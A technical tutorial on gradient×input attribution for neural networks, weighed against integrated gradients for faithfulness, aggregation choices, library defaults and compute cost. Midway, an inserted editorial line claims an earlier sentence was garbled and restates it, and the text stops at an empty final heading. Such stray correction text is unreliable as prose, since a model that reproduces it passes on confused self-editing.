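# Gradient×input attribution: how to compute it, what it costs, and when integrated gradients is worth more

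## What attribution scores are and how they are judged

Gradient×input explains one output of a neural network by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. The score is the input value multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The best-known alternative, integrated gradients (IG), averages gradients over many points and needs correspondingly more computation. People often choose gradient×input as a compromise between quality and computation. Whether it is a sensible one depends on what "quality" means, and the two usual ways of measuring quality can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

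Take a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, and give it a six-word review: *Slow start but superb acting. Dana*. Dana is the reviewer's signature. (The review is invented, and so are all the numbers attached to it below.)

The network works on numbers, so the software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. In the forward pass, the network's layers transform these embeddings into one raw score per class, called a logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If the positive logit is 2.4 and the negative logit is −0.8, "positive" gets a probability of 96%.

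An attribution score always concerns a single output number, the target score, which here is the positive logit. The backward pass runs from the target score back through the layers to the embeddings and produces the gradient. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the target score would change if that number changed slightly.

### The two definitions

A gradient by itself measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as contribution. In a linear model with $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is the coefficient $w_1$, but what $x_1$ adds to the output is $w_1x_1$. People who debug linear models routinely look at these products, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and the gradient is the natural stand-in for the coefficient in a deep network. That gives gradient×input:

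$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is one number in the input and $f$ is the target score. Suppose the embedding of *superb* has just two numbers, 0.5 and 2.0 (real ones have hundreds or thousands), and the gradients there are 0.6 and 0.8. The products are 0.3 and 1.6. Adding them gives the word a score of 1.9, though addition is only one possible rule of aggregation, that is, of turning the many scores of one embedding into one score for the token.

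IG needs a second input to compare with, the baseline $x'$, which is meant to represent the absence of information. For images Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture, and for text an embedding of all zeros. IG then follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\times\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

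The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of points, called integration steps, so IG computes the gradient many times, while gradient×input computes it once. If the two gradient components for *superb* average 0.6 and 1.1 along the line from zero, IG gives the word a score of 0.3 + 2.2 = 2.5, compared with 1.9 from gradient×input.

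Gradient×input has a baseline too, although its formula doesn't show one. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at one point, gives

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

and the terms on the right are exactly the gradient×input scores, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) sets out in a short proof. So the method estimates what would happen if the input went all the way to zero, using only the slope at the place where the input now stands. For a linear function the estimate is exact and IG with a zero baseline gives identical scores. Any disagreement between the two methods, given that baseline, comes from the function's curvature. The extreme case is saturation, where the output has levelled off and the slope is near zero although the input mattered. IG also has completeness,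 meaning that its scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which gradient×input in general lacks.

### Where the product came from

The plain gradient came first. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked an image's pixels by the absolute value of the gradient of a class's logit, without multiplying by the pixel values, and called the result a saliency map.

Papers disagree about who first multiplied the gradient by the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite Simonyan's paper and a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues, but the saliency map in Simonyan's paper contains no such product, and Simonyan and colleagues mention the Baehrens paper only as an earlier use of a similar technique. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) credits *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*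 (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016). There is an earlier example for text in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014), where Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas wanted the derivative with respect to a word itself, not just its embedding. They represented each word as a vector with a 1 at its place in the dictionary and 0 everywhere else, so the chain rule gave the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at that embedding. This is gradient×input summed over the embedding, except that they took the absolute value and differentiated a loss (a measure of the prediction's error), where later work uses a logit.

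The idea can be traced back further, to Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* in the late 1980s. They wanted to estimate how much a network's error would grow if they removed a unit. They attached an imaginary gate to each unit, open at 1 and closed at 0, and used the derivative of the error with respect to the gate to estimate the effect of closing it. By the chain rule, that derivative equals the unit's activation times the gradient at the unit's gated output, although Mozer and Smolensky don't write it that way. They used it to trim networks, not to explain single predictions.

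Gradient×input appears in its present form, as a general improvement on saliency maps, in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). The circulating text refers to a 2017 successor paper, so it has been revised at least once and can't be dated precisely enough to establish priority over Kindermans and colleagues. The paper uses gradient×input as a baseline for its own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference activation. In the DNA example that the paper plots, DeepLIFT found both of the patterns that defined the positive class, while gradient×input missed one. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed IG in 2017.

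Kindermans and colleagues proved that for networks with only ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of a group of values), gradient×input equals one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output score back layer by layer. Shrikumar and colleagues derive much the same equivalence. Kindermans and colleagues also found that gradient×input gave very crisp maps on clean images of handwritten digits, partly because black pixels have the value zero and so score zero whatever the gradient. As they added noise to the images, these maps got worse, while the plain gradient's maps stayed fairly stable. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the multiplication by the input as a filter that is independent of the model. That seems to me a useful observation, because some of what looks convincing in such a map comes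 from the picture rather than the network.

### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Anyone choosing between gradient×input and integrated gradients weighs plausibility and faithfulness against compute, measured in passes through the network or in seconds.

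In the Dana example, suppose nearly every training review signed *Dana* was positive, and the classifier learned to rely on the signature. Deleting *superb* lowers the probability of "positive" from 96% to 94%, while deleting *Dana* lowers it to 35%. If an attribution method ranks *superb* and *acting* highest, a reader will find this convincing, because a person would point to the same words, and will come away believing something false about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and argues against pursuing plausibility at all.

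### Average precision against human annotations

To measure plausibility, researchers ask annotators to mark the words that justify a label, then check whether those words get the highest attribution scores. The usual statistic is average precision. To compute it, researchers sort the words from highest score to lowest. For each marked word, they calculate the share of words up to and including it that annotators marked. They then average those shares.

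Suppose annotators marked *superb* and *acting*. The misleading ranking puts these two first, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/2 and the average precision is a perfect 1.0. A ranking that starts with *Dana*, followed by *superb* and *acting*, gives shares of 1/2 and 2/3, which average about 0.58. This second ranking describes the model better but scores lower, because average precision measures only agreement with people. Atanasova and colleagues, who average it over whole datasets, note that agreement need not mean that the scores explain the model's predictions. They also compute the scores for the correct label, whatever the model predicted.

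The raw number depends heavily on how much the annotators marked. In Atanasova and colleagues' tweets, annotators marked about 10 of 20 words on average, so a random ranking should score near 0.5. In their film reviews, with about 56 of 835 words marked, it should score about 0.07. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven annotated text datasets, reports a closely related statistic, the area under the precision-recall curve. On its commonsense questions, random scores got 0.594, slightly more than the plain gradient's 0.585.

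### The deletion test

Faithfulness can't be checked against known correct scores, because nobody can mark the words that a network really used. The deletion test checks it indirectly by masking the words with the highest scores. If the scores are faithful, the output should change a lot.

DeYoung and colleagues split the test into two parts. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full text, $r$ the top-scored words, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them.

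- Comprehensiveness is $m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$, the drop after removing the top words. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is $m(x) - m(r)$, the drop after keeping only the top words. Lower is better, despite the name, and it can go below zero if the model is more confident on the fragment than on the whole.

If removing *superb* and *acting*, the top two words in the misleading ranking, lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.93, comprehensiveness is 0.03. If keeping only those two words lowers it from 0.96 to 0.55, sufficiency is 0.41. For the ranking that starts with *Dana* and *superb*, suppose the probability is 0.33 with those two words removed and 0.95 with only those two kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.63 and sufficiency is 0.01. This ranking scores better on both metrics, whereas the misleading one scored better on average precision.

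The number of tokens to remove is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues average the results of removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Atanasova and colleagues mask from 0 to 100% of tokens in steps of ten percentage points, measure the model's performance on the whole dataset at each step, and summarize the resulting curve by the area under it.

The reversal also happens with real text, as in these *ERASER* results on film reviews for three kinds of score. Attention uses the weights with which the network mixes information from different tokens, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the text.

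| Scores | Agreement with annotators (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Plain gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention ranks first on human agreement, followed by gradient and then LIME, and the order is reversed on comprehensiveness. LIME may have an advantage on comprehensiveness because it builds its scores from altered texts and the test also alters texts. The table doesn't include gradient×input, so it can't be used to judge that method, but it does show why a good result on human agreement can't substitute for one on faithfulness.

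The deletion test can also mislead, because a review with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem for altered images. They could not think of an empirical test that would separate the effects of altering the data from those of a faulty model or attribution method, so they argued for IG from axioms instead.

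*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as masking a token, and a stated tolerance. Scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. The paper argues that gradient methods do not meet this standard because local sensitivity does not match the size of the change. This objection is serious for gradient×input, which extrapolates from a local slope all the way to zero, but the size of the error depends on how curved the model is along that path.

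*ICE* (2026), which covers seven models and six languages, reports that its faithfulness results also depend on the intervention operator (how the text is altered) across languages, for both attention and gradient scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a random ranking on the same model with the same masking method. On the film reviews above, random scores reach a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.142 for the plain gradient.

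*The last sentence of "Where the product came from" was garbled. It should read:* *Robust Explainability* describes the multiplication as a filter that is independent of the model, so some of what looks convincing in such a map comes from the picture rather than the network.

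## Computing the scores for one prediction

Gradient×input needs only a few lines of code beyond those that run the model. For a classifier and the review signed by Dana, they look like this in pseudocode:

```
wanted = "positive"                   # choose the target score
x      = embed(tokenize(review))      # one row of numbers per token
logits = model(x)                     # forward pass
g      = gradient(logits[wanted], x)  # backward pass, same shape as x
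scores = row_sums(g * x)              # multiply, then aggregate per token
shown  = scores / max(abs(scores))    # normalize, for display only
```

The gradient has to be taken at the embeddings rather than at the token numbers, because a token number is only a position in the vocabulary. If *superb* is number 21,688, number 21,689 is some unrelated word, so a slope between the two is meaningless. Here the backward pass differentiates the prediction with respect to the input (Covert and Lee, 2022, *Propagation-based explanations*), whereas in training it differentiates the loss with respect to the weights.

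Dropout, which switches off random units during training, must be off, or the scores will vary from run to run. This is easy to get wrong. In a Stanford course notebook by Potts (2022), a helper function puts the model back into training mode after each prediction, so every attribution after the first runs with dropout on. Rounding can also change the scores, since large models often compute in 16-bit numbers. The sample code of LXT, a library for explaining transformers, converts the products to 32 bits before adding them. The rest of that code is nearly the same as the procedure above, but LXT also alters the backward pass, so its scores aren't plain gradient×input. In models where a normalization layer directly follows the embeddings, the scores also depend on whether the gradient is taken before or after that layer.

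### What the product estimates

The Taylor expansion given earlier sets the whole input to zero, but it works for a single token too. If $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $g_t$ the gradient there, and $g_t \cdot x_t$ the sum of the products of their matching numbers, then

$$f(x \text{ with token } t \text{ at zero}) \approx f(x) - g_t \cdot x_t$$

A token's score therefore estimates how far the target score would fall if that token's embedding became zero and the others stayed the same. Covert and Lee compare this with occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in the output. For text, Yin and Neubig (2022) point out in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that erasing tokens measures the change directly but takes another run of the model for each token, while gradients only approximate the change.

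For a linear model, the estimate is exact. For example, $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ outputs 5 when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the scores are 6 and −2. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by exactly 6, to −1. The scores add up to 4 rather than 5 because the constant belongs to neither input. Even for a linear model, the sum of the scores approximates the output only if the constant is small, though a comment in the sample code of *Direct Torch Gradient Methods*, from the R package innsight, describes the sum as an approximation of the output.

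Curvature makes the estimate wrong. If $f = x^2$ and $x = 3$, the slope is 6 and the score is 18, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by only 9. Interactions between inputs cause double counting. If $f = x_1x_2$ with inputs 2 and 3, the output is 6 and each input scores 6. Each score is correct on its own, since setting either input to zero removes the whole output, but the scores add up to 12. The same can happen with words that work only in combination, such as *not* and *bad*.

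The way a program encodes its input determines which colour counts as zero, so the same picture and classifier can produce different maps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black, so black pixels always score zero. Many image pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training images, which makes that average colour zero, and black pixels can then have nonzero scores.

One can also replace zero with a reference that suits the question. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, convert an image of one class into a similar image of another class and multiply the gradient at the converted image by the difference between the two images. Features that the images share therefore score zero. This method requires a generative network for each pair of classes.

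For an embedding, zero is harder to interpret. Usually no word in the vocabulary has an all-zero embedding, so the estimate is for an input that the network was never trained on. Zeroing a word's embedding also differs from deleting the word, because the zeroed token keeps its position and the later words don't move up by one place.

### Logit, probability or loss

The softmax links the three usual target scores. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability, the gradient of the log-probability is

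$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

The gradient of the probability is this expression times $p_c$. If $c$ is the correct class, the usual classification loss is minus the log-probability of $c$, so its gradient is the same expression with the sign reversed. Within one prediction, the log-probability, the probability and the loss therefore rank the tokens identically by absolute score. The logit can rank them differently because its gradient lacks the sum over the other classes.

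This omission can mislead. Suppose *acting* scores 0.5 on both the positive and the negative logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so to first order *acting* has no influence on the choice of class. Its score would still be 0.5 in an explanation of the positive logit alone.

Probability takes the rival classes into account, but it flattens out near 0 and 1. The review has logits of 2.4 for "positive" and −0.8 for "negative", which give "positive" a probability of 96%. Suppose one word scores 1.9 on the positive logit and −0.6 on the negative. By those estimates, zeroing the word would change the logits to 0.5 and −0.2, lowering the probability to 67%. With probability itself as the target, the word scores only 0.094, which implies a fall to 87%. The estimates differ because the slope of the softmax is already small at 96%. At probabilities much closer to 1, the scores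 can become so small that rounding errors matter.

The loss requires a correct label. If the model predicts "negative" and the label is "positive", scores for the loss explain "positive", a class that the model didn't choose. Their signs also have the reverse meaning, because a positive score marks a word that increases the loss. The loss is the natural target for studying mistakes across a labelled dataset, but you don't need it to explain one prediction.

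### One output instead of another

The difference between two logits avoids both weaknesses. Any shift common to both logits cancels, and the softmax doesn't flatten the difference, because $z_a - z_b = \log(p_a/p_b)$. With two classes, this is the obvious choice. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so the user has to choose which two to compare.

Yin and Neubig call the rival the foil. Their contrastive version of gradient×input is

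$$S(x_t) = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{foil}})}{\partial x_t}$$

which equals the token's score for the target minus its score for the foil. One backward pass from the difference is enough. In their example, GPT-2 continues *Can you stop the dog from* with *barking*. Ordinary gradient×input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here *from*. That is reasonable, since *from* calls for a verb ending in *-ing*, but it doesn't explain why the verb was *barking*. With *crying* as the foil, *dog* stands out. With *walking* as the foil, *stop* does.

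To test the idea, they used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct choice in each pair. In *Many teenagers were helping themselves*, for example, *teenagers* rules out *herself*. On GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), contrastive scores matched these words better overall than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, because the rules pick the word a grammarian would point to, but the models may have relied on something else. In a separate study, people guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, and contrastive explanations significantly improved their guesses, which is more direct evidence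 about the model's behaviour.

Sometimes there is no natural foil, as when a translation has many acceptable next words. For these cases, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers two targets for the distribution as a whole. The first uses the direction in the last hidden layer along which the distribution changes fastest. The distance between the original and altered distributions would not work as a target, because it is at its minimum at the original input and so has zero gradient there. The second target is the length of the last hidden state, which controls how sharply peaked the distribution is. Each target takes a single backward pass.

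When Liu and colleagues removed the top-scored tokens, these targets did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But their method scores a token by the length of its gradient, without multiplying by the embedding, so it differs from gradient×input in both the formula and the target.

### One token or a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time and reads each token back as input for the next. When it translates *The dog is black* as *Le chien est noir*, the inputs for *noir* include *Le chien est* as well as the English sentence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses this example to separate several questions that people often confuse. If every input token can receive a score, the scores for *noir* concentrate on *Le chien est*, which helps predict the next word, but if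 only prompt tokens can receive one, the scores concentrate on *black*.

Nguyen calls reading scores of the first sort as a statement about the prompt the "self-attribution fallacy". Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the highest scores fall on the words of the summary just before it. The scores only show which tokens helped to predict the next one, so they don't establish that the source document played no part. In Nguyen's experiment on 120 factual questions, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. These are IG scores from a single model and may not hold for gradient×input, but the same misreading is possible with any method that scores generated tokens.

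You can restrict gradient×input to the prompt by dropping the generated tokens' scores before normalizing. This needs no new computation, because each token's score depends only on its own embedding and the gradient at the actual input. In IG, the restriction also changes the prompt tokens' scores, because the generated tokens then keep their actual embeddings along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

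To explain a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, the usual target is its log-probability:

$$\log p(y_{1:T}\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the term for each answer token, and one backward pass from the sum of these terms gives the scores. Each prompt token's score is the sum of its scores for the separate answer tokens, which is useful for finding what in the prompt shaped the answer overall. But a prompt word that favours one answer token and counts against another can have a total score near zero, and answer tokens that the model was almost certain of contribute very little. If the question is about a single name or number in the answer, it is better to score that token alone, preferably against the alternative the reader expected.

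### From many numbers to one score per token

The aggregation rule can change how the tokens rank, as an example with two-dimensional embeddings shows. The words come from another invented review, and the target is again the positive logit.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Products | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
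| dull | (−1, 2) | (0.5, −0.6) | (−0.5, −1.2) | −1.7 | −0.85 | 1.30 |
| but | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared products. *Film* ranks last by the absolute value of the sum but second by the L2 norm, with four times the score of *but*. The mean is the sum divided by the number of embedding dimensions, which is the same for every token. It therefore ranks the tokens exactly as the sum does, but only the sum keeps the scale of the target score.

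The two products for *film* cancel. Zeroing the first number in its embedding would lower the positive logit by an estimated 0.2, and zeroing the second would raise it by the same amount. Removing the word zeroes both numbers, so the estimated effect is zero. Only the sum of the products estimates the effect of removing a word. The L2 norm squares the products, which prevents the cancellation but also discards the sign, so you can't tell from the norm of 1.30 for *dull* that the word counts against "positive".

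Another drawback of the L2 norm is that it depends on the axes used to write the embeddings. Rotating the axes, and the next layer's weights with them, doesn't change any of the model's outputs. If the first axis is rotated to point along the embedding of *film*, the embedding becomes (1.12, 0) and the gradient, which is at right angles to it, becomes (0, 0.45) or (0, −0.45). Both products are then zero, so the L2 norm drops from 0.28 to 0. The sum is zero before and after the rotation.

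The norm can still be useful when the sum is zero. A zero sum means only that the target score is flat at the input in the direction of the zero vector. The score may change further along, and large products that cancel are a hint that the model does respond to the word. Which rule works better on real text has to be tested, and Atanasova and colleagues tested gradient×input with both the mean and the L2 norm.

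When summing, one can keep the sign or take absolute values. Signed scores separate the words that support an output from those that oppose it. Absolute values, which Eckstein and colleagues use for images, show only how much each part matters. In a deletion test where the probability should fall, ranking by absolute value would remove *dull* first, and the probability of "positive" would probably rise. The order of operations also matters, since for *film*, taking the absolute value after adding gives 0, while taking it before gives 0.4.

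Tokenizers often split words, so the token scores must be combined again to get a score for each word. Suppose *superb* is split into *super*, with a score of 1.2, and *b*, with 0.7. The sum is 1.9 and the mean is 0.95. The sum estimates the contribution of the whole word, apart from interactions between its pieces. Averaging shrinks the scores of words with many pieces, which are often rare words.

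Normalization for display should keep zero at zero. Dividing by the largest absolute score turns the sums 0, −1.7 and 0.1 into 0, −1 and 0.06. For a RoBERTa sentiment model, Potts's notebook instead subtracts the mean from its IG scores and divides by the norm of the original scores. This would turn the same three sums into 0.31, −0.69 and 0.37, so *film* would be coloured as a supporting word although its score is zero. Any rescaling within one text also makes scores impossible to compare between texts, so the raw scores are worth keeping.

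### What the libraries do by default

Gradient×input can produce different numbers in different software. The table lists its defaults in three Python libraries, taken from their code or documentation. Captum is a general attribution library for PyTorch, ferret compares explanations of text classifiers, and Inseq explains generated text.

| Library | Target score | From embedding to token | Normalization |
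|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Whatever output the user supplies | None | None |
| ferret | Logit of class 1 | Signed sum | None |
| Inseq | Probability of the generated token | Depends on the output class | Yes |

Captum returns the signed products in the shape of the input. The scores apply to a logit if the model's function returns logits, or to a probability if the function ends in a softmax. For text, the user has to pass in embeddings and add up the products afterwards. For hidden layers, Captum has Layer Gradient X Activation, which its *Algorithm Descriptions* present as the counterpart of the input method.

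Both ferret and Inseq call Captum for the gradients and add their own choices. A comment in Inseq's aggregation code gives the sum as the default for scores with one value per embedding dimension, but the fallback in the code is the mean, and the object that holds the scores can override it, so it is safer to name the rule explicitly. To merge the pieces of a word, Inseq keeps the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign, so *superb* would get 1.2. Interpreto, another library for language models, takes the mean and uses logits by default. For contrastive scores, Inseq's *Step Functions* include Yin and Neubig's difference of logits and a variant with probabilities.

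ferret's default target is class 1 whatever the model predicts. If class 1 is "positive" and the model labels a review negative, the default scores explain the label that it rejected. ferret also uses padding tokens as the baseline for IG, and their learned embeddings need not be zero, while the implicit baseline of gradient×input is zero. Since ferret keeps the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text in the IG baseline, IG scores them at exactly zero, but gradient×input can give them any score. A comparison of the two methods with ferret's defaults therefore changes the baseline as well as the number of gradients.

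## Counting the compute cost

Matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the computation in a large network, so counting multiplications gives a rough comparison of attribution methods. In a forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weight matrix once. In training, the backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size at each layer. One computes the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the backward pass passes to the previous layer, and the other computes the gradient with respect to the weights. A backward pass in training therefore takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

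| Method | Passes | Cost in units | 500 tokens, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |
| IG with *m* steps | *m* forward, *m* backward | 3*m* | 150 |
| Masking each of *n* tokens in turn | *n* + 1 forward | *n* + 1 | 501 |

Masking needs one pass for the intact text and one for each token, so it takes less compute than IG on short texts. With 50 IG steps, the two methods take the same compute at 149 tokens. If the review signed by Dana splits into eight tokens, masking takes 9 units and IG still takes 150.

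Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives the same counts but doesn't compare the compute needed for forward and backward passes. It lists masking, which it calls feature ablation, as one forward pass per feature. In text, every number in an embedding is a separate feature unless the user groups the numbers of each embedding. Without grouping, a 500-token text with 4,096 numbers per embedding takes about two million passes instead of 500.

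### What the rule assumes

The figure of 2 for a backward pass comes from training, which needs gradients with respect to the weights. Attribution doesn't use those gradients, so a program that freezes the weights can skip computing them, which brings the figure down towards 1. It stays slightly above 1 because attention multiplies activations by other activations, and both sides need gradients. The totals in the example then move from 3, 150 and 501 towards 2, 100 and 501. IG still takes *m* times as much compute as gradient×input.

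The rule also assumes a single baseline and a single path from it. *XU-RS* (2026) describes an IG calculation with 128 baselines and 512 to 2,048 steps for each, which needed 73,216 gradients, or about 220,000 units. Sequential IG, a variant that moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real value, needs a separate path for every word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) used 300 steps for plain IG on every dataset, but the sequential variant needed so much compute that it was limited to 50 steps on all but one dataset, which consisted of short snippets. The time per step also varies. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports 1.6 milliseconds per step for plain IG and 31.7 for GIG, another variant.

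The table covers a single target score. Explaining each token of a generated answer separately takes one backward pass per token, but they can all share one forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer. For *T* answer tokens, gradient×input therefore takes 1 + 2*T* units, and IG takes *m* times that. Masking needs no extra passes, because each forward pass shows how the probabilities of all the answer tokens change. With a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer, gradient×input takes 201 units, masking the prompt tokens takes 501, and 50-step IG takes 10,050. With the same prompt, masking takes less compute than gradient×input once the answer exceeds 250 tokens. If the target is the log-probability of the whole answer, one backward pass replaces the *T* separate ones.

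### Memory

In a plain forward pass, the program can discard a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs them again, so the program has to keep them for every layer. In a model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and 16-bit arithmetic, one array the size of a layer's output takes about 4 MB for 500 tokens. The backward pass needs many such arrays in each layer, so the total is very roughly 2 GB. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 GB, so gradient×input usually fits if the model leaves a little memory free.

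Computing gradients takes extra memory. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that it used more GPU memory than plain evaluation, even with a smaller batch. *GRADE* (2026), which uses gradients to detect gaps in a model's knowledge, reports at most 20.9% more memory for one backward pass per reasoning step.

If memory is limited, the program can keep only some of the activations and recompute the others during the backward pass. Recomputing them takes up to one extra forward pass, which raises gradient×input from 3 units to as much as about 4, and IG from 3*m* to as much as about 4*m*. Storing the weights in fewer bits also saves memory. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran both methods on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model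 on a single 80 GB GPU by storing the weights in 4 bits.

### Batching the steps

The gradients at different integration steps don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute many of them at once. This takes less time if the GPU has idle capacity, though the total amount of computation is the same. Memory limits the batch size because each step needs its own activations. At 2 GB per step, a batch of 50 would need 100 GB.

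Captum splits the steps into chunks, processes them one after another and adds up the results. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) also spread the steps over several GPUs in *Captum*. With 2,990 steps on one image and an older image classifier, VGG19, IG took 41.6 seconds on one GPU and 15.1 seconds on eight. Eight GPUs were 2.8 times faster, but total GPU time rose from 42 to 120 seconds.

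Batching the *m* steps of integrated gradients does little to narrow the gap in running time when scoring a whole dataset. Gradient×input can fill the GPU just as well by processing many texts in one batch, so the ratio of the two methods' running times moves back towards *m*.

### Measured times on language models

Huang and Chan timed both methods on film reviews with one 48 GB RTX 6000 Ada GPU. They ran IG with 16 steps in batches of eight, partly to save memory. The table gives the average time per review in seconds. The attention scores need only a forward pass, and Value Zeroing blanks out one token at a time inside the network.

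| Model | Attention | Gradient×input | IG, 16 steps | Value Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 6.45 | 45.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.80 | 9.05 | 47.80 |

Gradient×input took 2.0 and 2.5 times as long as the attention scores, within the rule's range of 2 to 3. IG took 10 and 11 times as long as gradient×input, compared with 16 under the rule. Batching and overhead that doesn't grow with the number of steps probably explain much of the gap. Huang and Chan don't report the token counts of the reviews, so the times can't be converted into time per token.

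*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) reports times that are much harder to interpret. They are for scoring contexts of about 640 words on an H100 GPU, using models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 20 IG steps. When the target was the next word, the IG job took 1.3 to 27 times as long as the gradient×input job, depending on the model, with a median of 18. When the target was the error in predicting readers' brain activity, IG was sometimes faster. On Gemma-2B it finished in under four hours, while gradient×input took more than eight days. IG can't need less computation than a single gradient, so something else must have differed between the jobs, and the times are better read as a record of what the project used than as a benchmark.

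Their peak memory figures are nearly the same for both methods, as expected if the IG steps ran one at a time. But the figure for a 7-billion-parameter model is 2.4 GB, which is too little to hold its weights at 16 bits, so it apparently excludes them. So for large language models, there are usable time comparisons but no equally clear comparison of total memory.

### Where the difference matters

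The extra compute for integrated gradients hardly matters when explaining a single prediction. On Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients takes about six seconds longer than gradient×input, which is a short wait for someone investigating one wrong answer. On a small model that takes 1.6 milliseconds per step, 50 steps take only 0.08 seconds.

An interactive tool that recomputes the scores whenever the user edits the text feels responsive if this takes 0.6 seconds, but not if it takes 6.5. If the tool also generates an answer, the generation may take longer than the attribution. *GRADE* reports that its backward pass adds at most 0.116 seconds, and at most 2.6%, to the time for each reasoning step. If those two maxima belong to the same model, the rest of the step takes about 4.5 seconds. That is far too long for one forward pass over a school maths problem, so it probably includes generating the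 step token by token.

At the speeds Huang and Chan report for Llama, processing 100,000 reviews would take about 18 hours with gradient×input and seven and a half days with IG.

The gap between gradient×input and IG is widest during training. Training already runs the backward pass from the loss to the embeddings to update them, so gradient×input scores for the loss take only one extra multiplication per embedding value, although dropout makes them noisy. Training a model to produce particular scores, for instance to ignore reviewers' names, takes more compute because the program must differentiate through the gradient calculation. Computing the scores takes 3 units and differentiating through that calculation takes about 6 more, which raises a training step from 3 units to about 9. With 50-step IG, a training step would take about 450 units.

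### ABLE, a case where cost decided

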